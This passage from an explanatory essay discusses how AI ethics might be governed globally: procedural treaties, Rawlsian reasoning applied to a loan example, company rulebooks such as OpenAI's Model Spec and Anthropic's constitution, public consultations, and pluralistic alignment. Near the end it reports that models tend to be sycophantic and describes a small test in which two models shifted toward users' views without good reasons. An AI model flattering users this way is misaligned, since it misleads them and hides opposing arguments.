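Countries could also agree on the steps a company or regulator must follow and leave the content open. Much of the Council of Europe's treaty already works this way. Governments must ensure that someone identifies an AI system's risks, takes account, where appropriate, of the people it may affect, keeps records and continues to monitor the system. They must also report to the other parties within two years of joining. UNESCO similarly recommends that governments introduce ethical impact assessments.

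Under such an agreement, the loan company would have to state which measure of fairness it uses in each country, test the system against that measure, publish the results and let an independent person hear appeals. Kenya could choose equal error rates, and Germany could choose a score that means the same thing for every group. A trader in either country would at least know which measure the company had promised to meet.

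Gabriel discusses another fair procedure, Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles as if they did not know who they would turn out to be. A delegate who did not know whether she would own the lender, work for it, or be a reliable borrower in a group with many defaults might think harder about wrongful refusals. Gabriel thinks people who reason this way might favour AI that benefits the worst off. But delegates can only imagine not knowing who they are, and they keep their own ideas of what a bad outcome is.

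A company can follow every step of a procedure and still do harm. It could carry out an impact assessment, record that reading text messages is intrusive, and read them anyway. Choosing a procedure is also a moral choice, because requiring companies to consult individual applicants gives less weight to families and villages than requiring them to consult communities. Defenders of procedures can accept both points and still argue that people are more willing to live with a decision they dislike if someone listened to them and they have a chance to reverse it. They can also add a few bans that consultation cannot override, such as a ban on lenders refusing people because of their race.

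### Rules written by AI companies

More than one billion people use AI systems such as chatbots directly each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). The companies that make the most popular systems publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents guide how the companies train their models, so a decision in California affects answers in Nairobi and Frankfurt without any government signing an agreement. Of everything discussed here, they come closest to a set of principles applied worldwide, though they are much further from being accepted worldwide.

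Both companies have had to decide what a model should do when people disagree about morality. OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not to push an agenda. This does not apply to every moral question. For example, a model should not suggest that both sides have a point about slavery or genocide.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to give balanced information on divisive political questions and, by default, not to share its opinions on them. The company says it wants Claude to treat ethics as an open subject of inquiry instead of assuming one theory. Where moral traditions disagree, it wants Claude to favour the parts that emphasise cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. The document also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for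 them, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

This partly resembles an overlapping consensus combined with a short list of prohibitions. But in Rawls's version the people themselves reach the consensus, while here a company estimates what they could accept.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched principles Anthropic already used. The company trained an experimental model on the public's list, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial models.

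In a more international exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It changed some of its rules in response and declined to change others.

About 1,000 people is enough for a decent opinion poll in one country, but split across 19 countries, that is only about 50 people each on average. More importantly, OpenAI and Anthropic decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. The people they consulted could advise them but not overrule them, which is close to the "participatory extraction" that Oguine and colleagues warn against. UNESCO's online consultation drew a similar number of responses, but governments negotiated the final text, and some of those governments answer to voters.

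The companies could reply that users are free to choose another chatbot, and that they can correct a mistake in weeks while a treaty takes years. Both points hold for many users, but less so for a borrower whose lender uses a chatbot to handle complaints, since she did not choose it and may not know whose rules it follows.

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose spreading this power among many legitimate centres of oversight. Communities could adapt AI systems to their own ideas of a good life, and users could decide which goals a system should help them pursue. They reject systems that impose their makers' values on people for their own good, and also systems that satisfy any preference at all. Avoiding both requires someone to decide which preferences a system should refuse to satisfy, and if several bodies share that power, they will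 decide differently.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to make AI systems reflect many people's values instead of one group's. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe three versions from earlier research. They are easiest to compare if a user asks a chatbot whether lenders should be allowed to use call records:

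- In the Overton version, the answers cover the whole range of reasonable views, including the arguments about privacy and about access to credit.
- In the steerable version, the model can answer from a chosen point of view, such as that of someone who puts privacy first.
- In the distributional version, the answers match public opinion, so that if 60 percent of a population would allow it, about 60 percent of the answers do too.

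Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a model can do well on such measures and still fail the person using it. Many models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with whatever the user says. The same model may agree with a lender who writes that call records are harmless and with a privacy campaigner who writes that they are a disgrace. Taken together, the answers look balanced, but neither user has seen any argument from the other side.

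One proposal is that a model discussing contested values should say that a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out where the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only when given a reason, not because the user angrily repeats himself. In a small test, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to move towards the user's view and rarely gave good reasons for doing so. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the test is better as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of how common it is now.

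This would make AI a poor tool for building a universal framework by stealth, which is probably a good thing. If a billion people hear only their own opinions or a company's repeated, they will have fewer chances to find out what they disagree about. Coeckelbergh hopes people can find common ground through dialogue, but that depends on their hearing views they do not already hold.

It does not free anyone from choosing between values. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whose idea of a "principled" change of mind should count, and accept that any system for scoring it will contain somebody's perspective. Developers also have to decide which disagreements are worth showing. If a user says that lenders should refuse people because of their race, presenting this as one of several reasonable views would be a moral choice, and so would declining to.

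Visible disagreement is also more useful in a conversation than in a decision. A chatbot can explain both sides of the argument about call records to a regulator, who can then take a month to think about it. But the scoring system has to either use the trader's records or leave them out, and the lender has to approve or refuse her loan.
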